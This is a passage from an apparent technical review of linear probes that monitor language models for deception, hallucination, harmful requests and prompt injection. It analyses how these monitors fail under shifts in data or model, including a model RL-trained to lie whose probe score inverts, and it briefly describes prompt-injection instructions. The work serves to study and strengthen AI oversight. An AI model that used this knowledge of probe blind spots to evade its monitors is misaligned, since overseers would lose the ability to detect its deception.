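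A component helps only if its source weight and its target gap have the same sign. A component that separates the target classes strongly, but in the opposite direction from the source, hurts transfer the most. For a difference-of-means probe, $w_k$ is $\delta_{s,k}$, so the source and target mean differences must have the same sign along that component. You can't tell whether they do from the sizes of the weights in either dataset.

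### With no target data

The source data allow only conditional forecasts. A researcher can measure the SNR on held-out source examples and calculate how far it would fall if the spread along the probe doubled or the mean difference turned by 60 degrees. If the source texts have attribute labels, the researcher can use the AUROC on each kind of pair to forecast the AUROC on any new mixture of the same groups. If there are several source datasets, training on one and testing on the rest at least shows how much the mean difference varies among them.

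Yoo and Skapars also tried to identify bad components without target data. They gave a language model the source examples at both extremes of each component and asked how likely the contrast was to help detect deception elsewhere. Descriptions such as "deny or deflect versus provide details" got higher ratings than ones about medical vocabulary. A probe restricted to the 19 top-rated components reached 0.881 on trading reports, closing 78% of the gap to the selection that used target labels. On underperformance it reached 0.662, closing 25% of the gap. The study covers one model and one source dataset, so the method may work less well elsewhere.

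None of these checks can detect variation that appears only in the target. For example, if every source prompt is in English, the source covariance does not show how much a change of language will spread the scores.

### With unlabelled target data

Unlabelled texts show how the scores are distributed, which is often enough to correct a threshold. If positives are rare, nearly all the texts are negatives, so the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate is close to the 99th percentile of the scores of all the texts.

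The same texts say much less about the ranking. The variance of all the scores combines the spread within classes with the gap between them:

$$\text{Var}(w \cdot x) = w^\top \Sigma_t w + \pi(1-\pi)(w^\top \delta_t)^2 .$$

Suppose the classes are balanced and this variance is 3.25. If the within-class variance is 1, the gap could be 3, for an AUROC of 0.98, or −3, for an AUROC of 0.02. If the within-class variance is 3.25, the gap is 0 and the AUROC is 0.5. A histogram with two humps would be evidence against a gap of 0, but it would look the same for gaps of 3 and −3. When only one text in a thousand is positive, a gap of 3 adds only 0.009 to the variance, and the histogram no longer shows two humps.

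Any forecast of the ranking from unlabelled data therefore requires an assumption about the labels. Density-ratio weighting assumes that the labelling rule hasn't changed. Ying and colleagues suggest finding the reference direction with an unsupervised method, so that the Mahalanobis cosine could be computed without labels. They haven't tested this, and the user would still have to decide which end of that direction is positive.

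Another approach compares several classifiers with each other. On many image and language tasks, plotting different neural networks' target accuracy against their source accuracy gives points near a straight line, once both accuracies are transformed by the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when this happens, the rate at which two networks give the same answer tends to follow the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a researcher can fit the line to agreement rates and use it to forecast target accuracy from source accuracy.

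Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter (2025), in *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data*, show that the pattern also occurs for linear classifiers. In their model, the agreement between two classifiers depends on their accuracies and on a Mahalanobis cosine that uses the within-class covariance. If the shift only rescales the mean difference or the covariance, every SNR changes by the same factor, so the accuracies of all linear classifiers lie exactly on one line. When the mean difference rotates, some probes lose more than others, and the accuracies may not lie exactly on a line.

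Two of their conditions may not hold for language-model probes. One restricts rotation, which is one of the main failures a user would want to forecast. The other concerns variance, which in activations lies mostly in a few directions. Baek and colleagues also find that in such cases similarity scores between classifiers vary widely and many pairs depart from the line. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that noisy data and nuisance features can also break the link between source and target accuracy.

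The method also needs classifiers that make different mistakes, which is a problem for difference-of-means probes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compares ways of producing such variety in linear probes trained by gradient descent on a frozen image model. With random starting weights, forecasts of accuracy on corrupted images had an average error of 14.6%. Training each probe on a different random tenth of the data gave an error of 35.9%, because the probes agreed too much on the corrupted images.

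A difference-of-means probe has no random initialization, so it varies only with the choice of examples. Two probes computed from random halves of a large dataset have nearly the same direction, including the same contribution from any correlated attribute. They will agree on almost every target text even if both rank the classes backwards. Comparing them measures sampling error but doesn't detect bias in the source data.

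### With a few labelled examples

Labels reveal the sign of the gap, and a few are enough to catch a severe failure. With $n$ labelled examples in each class and roughly Gaussian scores of equal spread, the standard error of the estimated SNR is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n} + \frac{s^2}{4n}} .$$

If the estimated SNR is −1.5 from ten examples per class, the 95% interval runs from about −2.5 to −0.5, so the ranking has almost certainly inverted. Distinguishing a good probe from a mediocre one takes more examples. An estimated SNR of 1.5 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.86, with an interval of about 0.71 to 0.94 for 20 examples per class and 0.80 to 0.90 for 100. These intervals don't depend on the number of dimensions, because the probe was fixed in advance, but finding the target's Fisher direction would still take several thousand examples.

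Labels also show whether the SNR fell because the gap shrank or because the spread grew.

Recall at a strict false-alarm rate is harder to measure. With 100 labelled negatives, a 1% threshold depends on a single example, so it is better to set the threshold on plentiful unlabelled texts and use the scarce labelled positives to measure recall. Measuring it is still necessary because recall can be low even when AUROC is high. Al Zami and colleagues report a logistic probe with an AUROC of 0.936 on a dataset in which models falsely deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary instruction answers, the probe caught none of the 139 lies.

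A small random sample can also miss the examples that would show that a probe relies on a spurious attribute. In the same dataset, 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge, and a rule that checks only whether a reply denies knowledge has an AUROC of 0.916. A role-play probe built from characters who deny what they know scored 0.919. The probe flagged 88% of the lies, but also 95% of the honest denials. Among replies that were all "I do not know the answer", its AUROC was 0.712, within the range that random directions reached. Only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers are denials, so a random sample of 20 honest answers would contain one or two, too few to show that the probe was detecting the wording.

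## Experiments that vary the amount of covariance correction

If the theory is right, changing how much a probe corrects for covariance should change where it fails. Three studies from 2026 come close to testing this. Each keeps the labelled data fixed and compares the mean difference with directions that correct for covariance to different degrees. One tests probes mainly on data similar to the training data, and the other two also transfer probes from one language model to another.

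### Hallucinations in prewritten answers

In August, *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* compared probes for hallucinations, which are false or unsupported answers. The researchers took factual and hallucinated answers from three existing datasets, fed them to three models of about 7 billion parameters, and read the activation at the last token. They averaged held-out AUROCs over the nine combinations of model and dataset:

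| Probe | Average AUROC | SNR implied by the binormal formula |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.834 | 1.37 |
| Shrinkage LDA | 0.920 | 1.99 |
| Logistic, no penalty | 0.928 | 2.07 |
| Logistic, strong penalty | 0.952 | 2.35 |
| Logistic, strong penalty, after whitening | 0.790 | 1.14 |

(The paper's own tables label the mean-difference column "Fisher", although that probe involves no inverse covariance.)

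The penalised logistic probe beat the mean difference in all nine combinations, by 0.09 to 0.16. The mean difference achieves about 58% of the available SNR when the logistic probe is the reference, compared with 69% when LDA is the reference. A small neural network came within 0.002 of the logistic probe in every combination, so a linear boundary was good enough and the mean difference did worse because of its direction.

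Whitening gave the worst result, even though it takes the covariance into account. After whitening, a strong penalty pulls the logistic probe toward the mean difference of the whitened data, $\Sigma^{-1/2}\delta$. In the original activation space, that direction is $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, the full Fisher correction with all its estimation error.

This error is large at these sample sizes. With four fifths of the data used for training, TruthfulQA has about 3,300 examples for 3,584 to 4,096 dimensions, so the estimated covariance cannot be inverted without regularisation. FaithDial has about 4,700, which makes the factor $\sqrt{1 - d/n}$ only 0.35 to 0.48. Only HaluEval, with 16,000 training examples, has enough for a full correction to keep more than 85% of the best SNR.

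The mean difference's score is slightly hard to interpret because the researchers rescaled each activation entry to unit variance before fitting any probe. In terms of the raw activations, their probe therefore divides each entry of the mean difference by that activation entry's variance, much like the naive Bayes rule that Bickel and Levina studied. A mean difference computed on raw activations could score higher or lower than 0.834.

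The study also reports the SNR along the mean difference for each combination, under the name Cohen's $d$, so we can check the binormal formula. The formula predicts the measured AUROC to within 0.004 on HaluEval and 0.016 on FaithDial, but its predictions are 0.05 to 0.07 too high on TruthfulQA. This may be due to overfitting if the researchers measured the SNR on the same texts they used to compute the mean difference, since TruthfulQA is the smallest dataset. The scores also failed a normality test in all nine combinations.

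### What removing the mean difference can show

The researchers also projected the mean difference out of the activations and trained a new logistic probe on what remained. Its AUROC averaged 0.499, and they concluded that the mean difference is necessary for detection.

This result follows from algebra. After the projection, both classes have exactly the same average activation in the training data. By the LEACE theorem, no linear predictor can then have a lower logistic loss than a constant, so the best weights are all zero and the probe gives every text the same score. The nine AUROCs, between 0.490 and 0.506, differ from 0.5 only because of numerical and sampling noise.

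The same thing would happen if the mean difference were a poor probe. In the two-dimensional example with variances of 1 and 16, the mean difference has an AUROC of 0.75 and the Fisher direction has 0.93. Projecting out $(2, 2)$ leaves only the direction $(1, -1)$, along which the classes have equal means, so detection falls to chance. The test gives the same result when the mean difference is the best possible direction, so it is weak evidence about geometry.

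Adding directions back is more informative because the outcome isn't fixed in advance. A probe that used the mean difference and four other directions reached 0.891, compared with 0.834 for the mean difference alone. The added directions probably help largely by letting the probe subtract noise that the mean difference picks up.

### Mean differences from different datasets

All these scores come from training and testing on the same dataset. Mean differences from different datasets were nearly perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine of 0.12. If a mean difference has an SNR of 1.5 on its own dataset and the spread of scores stays the same, a cosine of 0.12 reduces the SNR to 0.18 and the AUROC to 0.55, so the probe would separate the classes poorly at any threshold.

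*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* attributes the low cosines to different kinds of hallucination. In support, it splits TruthfulQA into two halves with different question categories and finds a cosine of 0.85 between their mean differences. But the halves also share a format and authors, so quirks of style specific to each dataset would produce the same result.

In a small pilot, the researchers applied the mean difference from prewritten TruthfulQA answers to 817 answers generated by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The AUROC was 0.477, with a standard error of about 0.02, so the ranking was at chance and possibly slightly inverted. The cosine between the old and new mean differences was −0.095. Under the same assumptions as before, the SNR formula predicts an AUROC of 0.46. The researchers did not repeat the comparison of LDA, logistic and whitened probes on new datasets, so the results don't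 show how much correction is best after a change of data.

### Carrying a probe to another model

Developers who replace a model need new probes. Retraining is easy if they still have the labelled texts, but they may have deleted the texts or have no right to share them. In November, *Train Once, Transfer Where?* tested whether a probe from the old model can work on the new one without labels.

The researchers ran 600 unlabelled sentences through both models. With $a_i$ and $b_i$ for the centred activations of sentence $i$ in the old and new model, they looked for the rotation that best matches one set to the other:

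$$R = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I} \sum_i \lVert b_i - R\,a_i \rVert^2, \qquad w_{\text{new}} = R\,w_{\text{old}} .$$

This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has a closed-form solution. If the models have different dimensions, $R$ is the nearest equivalent of a rotation. The probe becomes a single vector in the new model's activation space.

They tried this with directions along the whole shrinkage family, from $\gamma = 0.001$, which applies almost the full correction, to $\gamma = 1$, the plain mean difference. Four tasks served as tests: harmful against harmless requests (hh-rlhf), truly unsafe prompts against harmless ones that sound dangerous (XSTest), true against false answers (TruthfulQA), and hard against easy maths problems (MATH-500). The table gives median AUROCs over 12 ordered pairs of models, both for the carried probe and for a "native" probe, trained and tested on the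 same model:

| Task | Probe | γ = 0.001 | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 1 (mean difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | Carried | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.964 | 0.973 | 0.978 |
| hh-rlhf | Native | 0.965 | 0.967 | 0.974 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| XSTest | Carried | 0.866 | 0.878 | 0.898 | 0.930 | 0.970 |
| XSTest | Native | 0.916 | 0.921 | 0.937 | 0.957 | 0.976 |
| TruthfulQA | Carried | 0.602 | 0.645 | 0.739 | 0.813 | 0.824 |
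| TruthfulQA | Native | 0.853 | 0.904 | 0.929 | 0.931 | 0.873 |
| MATH-500 | Carried | 0.608 | 0.610 | 0.614 | 0.669 | 0.776 |
| MATH-500 | Native | 0.736 | 0.738 | 0.750 | 0.778 | 0.787 |

The carried probes improve on all four tasks as the correction is removed, but the native probes also improve on three of them. The training sets contain only 108 to 300 examples for at least 2,560 dimensions, so the correction mostly adds noise. On those three tasks, the mean difference would be the right choice even if the model had not changed.

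TruthfulQA is the exception, because the last step to the plain mean difference lowers the native AUROC but still raises the carried one. So the best amount of correction on the old model is not the best amount after transfer. On all four tasks, the gap between carried and native probes also narrows as the correction is removed. On TruthfulQA, the carried probe's above-chance AUROC is 28% of the native probe's at $\gamma = 0.001$ and 86% at $\gamma = 1$.

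Adding two more model families gave 18 new pairs, and the mean difference again transferred best on all four tasks. At a slightly earlier layer, $\gamma = 0.9$ did marginally better than the mean difference on XSTest and TruthfulQA. The two are hard to tell apart there, but both did far better than strong correction.

The mean difference also beat logistic probes, by 0.054 on average over the four tasks and all 30 pairs. Cross-validation on the old model selected weak penalties for the logistic probes, which led to directions with a cosine of only 0.34 to 0.52 to the mean difference. The advantage was clear on XSTest and MATH-500, but on hh-rlhf and TruthfulQA it could be due to chance once the intervals account for pairs sharing models.

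### Why less correction transferred better

A corrected probe relies more on low-variance directions, so it should lose more performance than the mean-difference probe if those directions don't correspond between models. To test this, the researchers took the eigenvectors of the old model's within-class covariance, rotated each into the new model, and scored the same held-out texts along both versions. The scores agreed better for eigenvectors with higher variance. The rank correlation between variance and agreement was positive in all 120 combinations of task and model pair, with medians between 0.44 and 0.62.

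Some of the mismatch might be sampling noise, so they also split each training set in half and computed a probe from each half. At $\gamma = 0.3$, two such probes in the same model had a cosine of only 0.08 to 0.18, compared with 0.78 to 0.97 for the mean difference. The direction of a corrected probe therefore depended mostly on the particular examples in its training set.

They then corrected the agreement between models for this noise, using a formula that Charles Spearman proposed in 1904:

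$$\rho^* = \frac{\text{cosine between probes from different models and different halves}}{\sqrt{\text{cosine within the old model} \times \text{cosine within the new model}}} .$$

A further adjustment accounts for the parts of each probe that 600 sentences are too few to map. Missing these parts lowers the figure for the mean difference by 10% to 30%. If noise and too few sentences were the only problems, the adjusted figure would be 1. It was between 0.21 and 0.63 for the mean difference, so even that direction differs between models. The adjusted figure was lower at $\gamma = 0.3$ than for the mean difference on all four tasks, but the gap was clear only on hh-rlhf and TruthfulQA. On the 18 new pairs, the hh-rlhf result reversed, with 0.58 at $\gamma = 0.3$ and 0.46 for the mean difference.

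Performance doesn't follow directly from these figures. On MATH-500, the carried and native mean differences had a raw cosine of about 0.13, but the carried probe kept 95% of the above-chance AUROC. Nearly perpendicular weights can produce similar rankings, as with the logistic probes of Ying and colleagues.

The most useful check tested whether logistic probes did worse than the mean difference only because of noise. If so, more training data should have narrowed the gap. This preregistered prediction failed on all four tasks. On XSTest, the gap grew from 0.034 with 50 examples to 0.064 with 200.

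On TruthfulQA, with $\gamma$ held at 0.1, increasing the training set from 30 to 300 examples raised the native AUROC from 0.826 to 0.889 but lowered the carried AUROC from 0.719 to 0.625. The corrected probe had learned real structure in the old model's covariance, but correcting for that structure was wrong for the new model.

Using more examples also increases the amount of correction. The estimated within-class covariance is nonzero in at most 28 directions with 30 examples and at most 298 with 300, so the additional data may have harmed transfer by letting the correction act on more directions. Either way, the result is hard to explain by sampling noise alone, because the same change helped on the old model.

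Another experiment varied the map instead of the probe. Equalising the variances before fitting the rotation improved the fit to the 600 sentences, raising the average cosine from 0.60 to 0.68, but lowered the carried mean difference's AUROC, averaged over the tasks, from 0.878 to 0.851. Ridge regression and neural networks also fitted the sentences better and transferred worse, even with 20,000 sentences. With 20,000 sentences, ridge regression shrank the lowest-variance quarter of directions about seven times as much as the highest-variance quarter. On MATH-500, about 40% of the native mean difference's squared length lies outside the highest-variance quarter, so a map that discards those directions loses part of the concept.

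### Two changes of data, with opposite results

The XSTest probes faced a change of data even on a single model, because they were trained on JailbreakBench, a different collection of harmful and harmless requests. The native mean difference stayed at an AUROC of 0.980 as the training set grew from 50 to 200 examples. The native logistic probe fell from 0.979 to 0.958, with a drop in each of the six models. Cross-validation on JailbreakBench chose weaker penalties as the training set grew, which presumably moved the logistic probe's direction further from the mean difference.

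This is fairly good evidence that a probe can fit its source too closely even when the model doesn't change. More data should reduce estimation error, so that error probably didn't cause the drop.

Prompt injection gave the opposite result. An injected prompt contains instructions meant to hijack a model, such as a command to ignore its earlier instructions. The researchers trained probes on 392 prompts from one collection and tested them on 116 from another:

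| Setting | Mean difference | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.889 | 0.944 |
| Carried, map fitted on encyclopaedia prose | 0.781 | 0.835 |
| Carried, map fitted on prose, code, dialogue and other languages | 0.887 | 0.944 |

The logistic probe is ahead by about 0.055 in every row. It was already ahead before the change of model, so its lead must come from the two collections of prompts. A labelling rule that stays the same while the mix of prompts changes would favour the logistic probe, but the study doesn't measure the means or covariances that could confirm this.

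The choice of sentences for fitting the map mattered more than the choice of probe. A more varied set of 600 sentences raised both probes' scores by about 0.1, nearly to their native level. The logistic result also depended on which average was subtracted from the activations, because the software penalised the offset along with the weights. Subtracting a different average lowered the carried probe's score from 0.835 to 0.797. The mean difference doesn't change when all activations shift by the same vector.

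### A threshold moved to new prompts

*Train Once, Transfer Where?* also set a threshold to give 5% false alarms on harmless prompts from the prompt-injection collection, then applied it to the harmless prompts in XSTest. The carried mean difference flagged 31% of them and the native one flagged 27%, so most of the increase from 5% came from the change of prompts.

If the scores of harmless prompts are Gaussian and their spread stays the same, a rise of only 1.15 standard deviations in their average is enough to raise the false positive rate from 5% to 31%. XSTest's harmless prompts are written to sound dangerous, so a rise of this size is unsurprising, although the AUROC of 0.97 did not reveal it.

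Setting the threshold on half of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts brought the false alarm rate on the other half back to 5%. This would happen for any probe, since the two halves are random samples of the same prompts. But with only 125 prompts to set the threshold, the rate still exceeded 10% in the worst 5% of random splits.

At the corrected threshold, the carried mean difference caught 81% of unsafe prompts and the carried logistic probe caught 51%, although their AUROCs differed by only about 0.06. Assuming equal spreads in the two classes, the binormal formula predicts 82% and 60%, which is very close for the mean difference but too high for the logistic probe. This could be because the spreads are unequal or the scores aren't Gaussian.

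### Where detection peaks

More labelled data improves the covariance estimate, so detection should then work best with more correction. Sadeghi and Becker had 2,944 TruthfulQA answers for estimation, about ten times as many as in the transfer study. They also had 1,000 restaurant and shop reviews for detecting positive sentiment. They tested 13 amounts of shrinkage and the plain mean difference in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B.

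Detection was best at $\gamma$ between about 0.25 and 0.75 for truthfulness and between 0.5 and 0.75 for sentiment. The best AUROCs were 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. On TruthfulQA, the peak was at a lower $\gamma$ than in the transfer study. The theory predicts this for a larger sample, but the two studies also differ in models, prompts and layers. Neither sweep reaches the true Fisher direction at its lowest $\gamma$, because both have fewer examples than dimensions.

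Gemma's mean difference did little better than chance as a detector, with an AUROC of 0.596 for truthfulness and 0.631 for sentiment. A partly corrected direction reached 0.968 and 0.978. For truthfulness, the mean difference achieved about 13% of the available SNR. Leaving sampling error aside, the Kantorovich bound implies that the largest within-class variance in Gemma is at least 230 times the smallest. Most of the mean difference's length must lie along very noisy directions that carry little information about the concept.

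Sadeghi and Becker mainly asked whether the direction that best detects a concept also best steers the model when added to its activations, and found that it doesn't. When they compared directions at an equal side effect on unrelated text, the best direction for steering was much closer to the mean difference, at $\gamma$ above 0.9, than the best direction for detection. Gemma's mean difference steered truthfulness well but hardly detected it, so success at steering doesn't show that a direction will make a good monitor.

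They also transferred probes between the three models, using linear maps fitted by ridge regression on 12,800 unlabelled texts. With the amount of shrinkage that worked best in the new model, each transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC there. AUROC compresses differences near 1, and on the SNR scale the same probes kept 65% to 79%.

The plain mean difference did not transfer reliably. Gemma's reached an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.58 in the other two models. Across the 12 combinations of model pair and concept, the AUROC of a transferred mean difference closely followed its AUROC in its original model, with a correlation of 0.98. A mean difference that performs poorly in its original model may therefore keep most of its performance after transfer and still be a bad probe. This could explain the apparent conflict with the transfer study, where the mean difference was the best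 choice for every task. That study used newer Gemma models, whose mean differences already detected true answers well before transfer, at 0.840 and 0.907.

The type of map probably isn't the reason for the disagreement. Sadeghi and Becker also tried a rotation with their partly corrected probes, and in 10 of the 12 cases it did about as well as ridge regression. It is unclear why the mean difference detects so much better in the newer Gemma models. The studies differ in prompt format and token position as well as model version.

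### How far a change of model resembles a change of data

Moving a probe to another model adds a source of error that new data on the same model does not. In effect, the map reconstructs the old model's activation $x$ from the new one, with some error $\varepsilon$, and the carried score is $w \cdot x + w \cdot \varepsilon$. Suppose the error is unrelated to the activation and the label, and has the same variance $s^2$ in every direction. The SNR is then

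$$\text{SNR} = \frac{w^\top \delta}{\sqrt{w^\top (\Sigma + s^2 I)\, w}},$$

and the best direction is $(\Sigma + s^2 I)^{-1}\delta$. This is the shrinkage family with $\lambda = s^2$. The worse the map, the closer the best direction is to the mean difference.

In the two-dimensional example, the Fisher direction has an AUROC of 0.93, and the mean difference has an AUROC of 0.75. Adding an error of variance 4 to both entries reduces these to 0.75 and 0.71. Above a variance of 8.5, the mean difference has the higher AUROC.

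The same assumption accounts for the eigenvector results. If an eigenvector has variance $e_k$, the correlation between the original and reconstructed scores along it is

$$r_k = \sqrt{\frac{e_k}{e_k + s^2}},$$

which is close to 1 for high-variance directions and close to 0 for low-variance ones. The pattern can therefore arise even if the two models represent weak features in the same way and the map is merely imprecise. The large improvement from a more varied set of sentences also suggests that the map causes much of the loss, at least for prompt injection.

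The transfer results fit the theory that correction hurts when the probe relies on low-variance directions that don't carry over. A change of model nearly guarantees that condition, but a change of data may not. New topics might add variance mainly along directions that were already noisy, in which case the correction computed from the source data would help. A correlated attribute might instead rotate the mean difference, an effect that mapping error does not reproduce.

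Changing the model can also change the labels if they describe the model's behavior. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* includes a sycophancy task in which a prompt is positive if the model switches its answer to agree with the user. On prompts where the user contradicted both models' answers, the two models' labels matched only 70% of the time. The mean difference carried over from the other model had an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.91 for one computed on the target model. The label differences explained 98% of that loss, so a better direction could have recovered almost none of it.

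When the data changes but the model stays the same, there is less evidence, and it is mixed. Less correction helped in the transfer from JailbreakBench to XSTest, but the logistic probe won on prompt injection. LDA beat the mean difference in four of six comparisons in the trivia experiments of Bhandari and colleagues, which had hundreds of examples per dimension. None of these experiments measured how much the target texts varied along the source's low-variance directions, so the theory can explain each result afterwards but could not have predicted which probe would win.

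## Experiments that vary class balance and confounded training data

The theory of mean differences also predicts that extra negatives will help only while positives are very scarce, and that an attribute correlated with the label in training can invert the probe's ranking if that correlation later reverses. Most experiments on these questions use logistic probes, so they test the theory only indirectly, but two of them include the plain mean difference.

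### Many negatives and few positives

Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes on 1 to 150 positives, with either equally many negatives or a much larger set. In one task, the probes detected spam among Enron emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9b, with 1,750 negatives in the larger set. In the other, they detected dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B, with 340 negatives. The honesty benchmark, MASK, first checks that the model knows the right answer and then pressures it to give a different one. The table shows how much the larger set of negatives changed performance, averaged over the five best probes:

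| Test data | Positives | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Enron emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| MASK | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Text-message spam, probes trained on Enron | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Text-message spam, probes trained on Enron | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

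The noise formula predicts that AUROC gains shrink as the number of positives grows. Extra negatives can at most halve the noise variance in the mean difference, which matters only if the noise was already large. In the earlier example with a gap of 4 in 100 dimensions, using 1,750 negatives raises AUROC by 0.07 with one positive, 0.04 with five, 0.02 with ten and 0.002 with fifty. The measured gains follow the same pattern and are similar in size, though the similar size is partly luck because the example's gap and dimension are arbitrary.

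None of these probes was a plain mean difference, which Tyagi and Heimersheim left for future work. The closest was a probe that compares a text's cosine similarity to the two class averages. Its score is

$$\cos(x, \hat\mu_1) - \cos(x, \hat\mu_0) = \frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert} \cdot \left(\frac{\hat\mu_1}{\lVert\hat\mu_1\rVert} - \frac{\hat\mu_0}{\lVert\hat\mu_0\rVert}\right).$$

If the two averages have the same length, the bracket points along the mean difference, although dividing by $\lVert x \rVert$ can still change the ranking. With 5 positives and 1,750 negatives, the positive average will usually be longer because averaging only five texts leaves more noise, so what all texts have in common no longer cancels. The study's logistic probes gave both classes equal total weight, which brings them closer to a mean difference, but the published gains are averaged over several kinds of probe.

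The benefit of more Enron negatives mostly disappeared on text messages. Extra negatives give a better estimate of the mean activation for legitimate Enron emails, but legitimate text messages may have a different mean. Recall on text messages fell even with 50 to 150 positives, enough that sampling noise should hardly matter, so the probes may have fitted details specific to Enron.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write extra spam from the few real examples. Doubling the positives with this synthetic spam raised AUROC by 0.026 for the five best probes, about as much as doubling them with real spam. Increasing them tenfold or twentyfold made results worse on average, and the cosine probe got much worse. The attribute decomposition suggests that this happens because the class average moves toward the generator's style. Only positives have the attribute "written by GPT-4o-mini",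 and its coefficient $g$ is the synthetic share of the positives, which is 0.5 after doubling and 0.95 after a twentyfold increase.

Reweighting existing examples adds no information and seems to have little effect. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), the training data for linear probes were heavily imbalanced, but giving the classes equal weight changed the probes' AUROC by between −2.1 and +0.4 percentage points. The largest drop came when probes were moved to other models.

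### Two labels that agree on every training example

An attribute correlated with the label can harm a probe much more than unequal class sizes can. In the extreme case, the attribute matches the label on every training example. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) sets up this case as a game in which the prompt tells a model a secret bit. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and the opposite to a rival.

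On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are identical, so the training labels don't determine which of them a probe detects. On rival trials, the two are opposites, so a probe with an AUROC of $A$ for the truth has an AUROC of $1 - A$ for the prescribed answer.

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied on every rival trial tested. At the final layer, logistic probes trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for identifying the truth on rival trials. Probes trained on both kinds of trial reached 1.000 on the same activations. The activations therefore still contained information about the truth, although the near-zero score could easily be mistaken for evidence that the model had stopped representing it.

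Under the decomposition, a mean difference computed from only ally trials is the sum of the truth vector and the prescribed-answer vector. Adding an equal number of rival trials makes the prescribed answer equally common in both classes, so its vector cancels out.

Training on both kinds of trial also used about twice as many examples, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The probe may also have read a copy of the bit from the prompt. In a harder version, an instructed model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. Probes trained on both kinds of trial still reached 1.000 in later layers, while those trained on ally trials fell no lower than 0.374 in one run.

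Validation on held-out data of the same kind cannot detect this problem. Jayabahu trained two probes for Llama-3.1-8B under different system prompts, and both classified held-out ally trials perfectly. On the same rival trials, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) describes a similar problem for probes meant to detect whether a model is being evaluated. If all the evaluation prompts look like benchmarks and all the deployment prompts are casual, a probe can reach nearly 100% accuracy from the format alone.

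### Lie detectors and role-play

Most training sets for lie detectors are confounded in less obvious ways. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin et al., 2026) investigates these confounds using 8,916 answers to yes-or-no questions from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered every question once as a helpful assistant and once as a character who rejects basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. An answer counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model believes as an ordinary assistant, even if the character would believe it.

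In these data the system prompt alone reveals the label, since every lie follows a character prompt and every true answer follows the assistant prompt. The researchers therefore made a second version that places both answers after the character prompt. They also built three tests that each oppose truth to one attribute:

- **Likelihood.** The prompt contains a long series of questions with mostly wrong answers, which a scoring rule rewards. After this, the model finds the wrong answer to the next question far more probable than the right one.
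- **Persona belief.** The system prompt says, for example, that Nora privately believes 7 × 6 is 13. The false answer agrees with Nora, but the prompt doesn't ask the model to agree.
- **Compliance.** The prompt demands an answer in a particular kind of bracket. The false answer uses the right bracket and the true answer uses the wrong one.

They tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions, and a new one. The AUROCs below are for Llama, and values above 0.5 mean that true answers tend to rank above false ones:

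| Training data | Method | Original prompts | Shared character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, no chat format | Logistic | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies | Logistic | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | Logistic | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
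| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | Principal components | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or be honest | Logistic | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | Logistic | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | Logistic | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | One-pair difference | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
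| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | One-pair difference | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe: chat statements plus forced wrong answers | Logistic | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Several probes got much worse when both answers followed the character prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe had an AUROC of 0.328 in that setup, compared with 0.991 when both answers followed the assistant prompt. Inserting text that the model would not have written there therefore does not fully explain the drop.

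Only the one-pair probes are differences of means, and each uses a single example per class. This maximizes sampling noise, so their results are weak evidence about mean differences computed from hundreds of texts.

### Why a score below chance is informative

The compliance test has 200 true and 200 false answers. For a probe unrelated to truth, the standard error of the AUROC would be about 0.03, so a score of 0.07 is about 15 standard errors below chance. Wider variation in the target scores can't push the AUROC below 0.5, so the gap between the average scores of true and false answers must have changed sign.

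Let $\delta_c$ be the truth vector and $\delta_a$ the compliance vector. In this test, every false answer complies and no true answer does, so the gap is

$$w^\top \delta_t = w^\top \delta_c - w^\top \delta_a .$$

It is negative only if compliance moves the score more than truth does.

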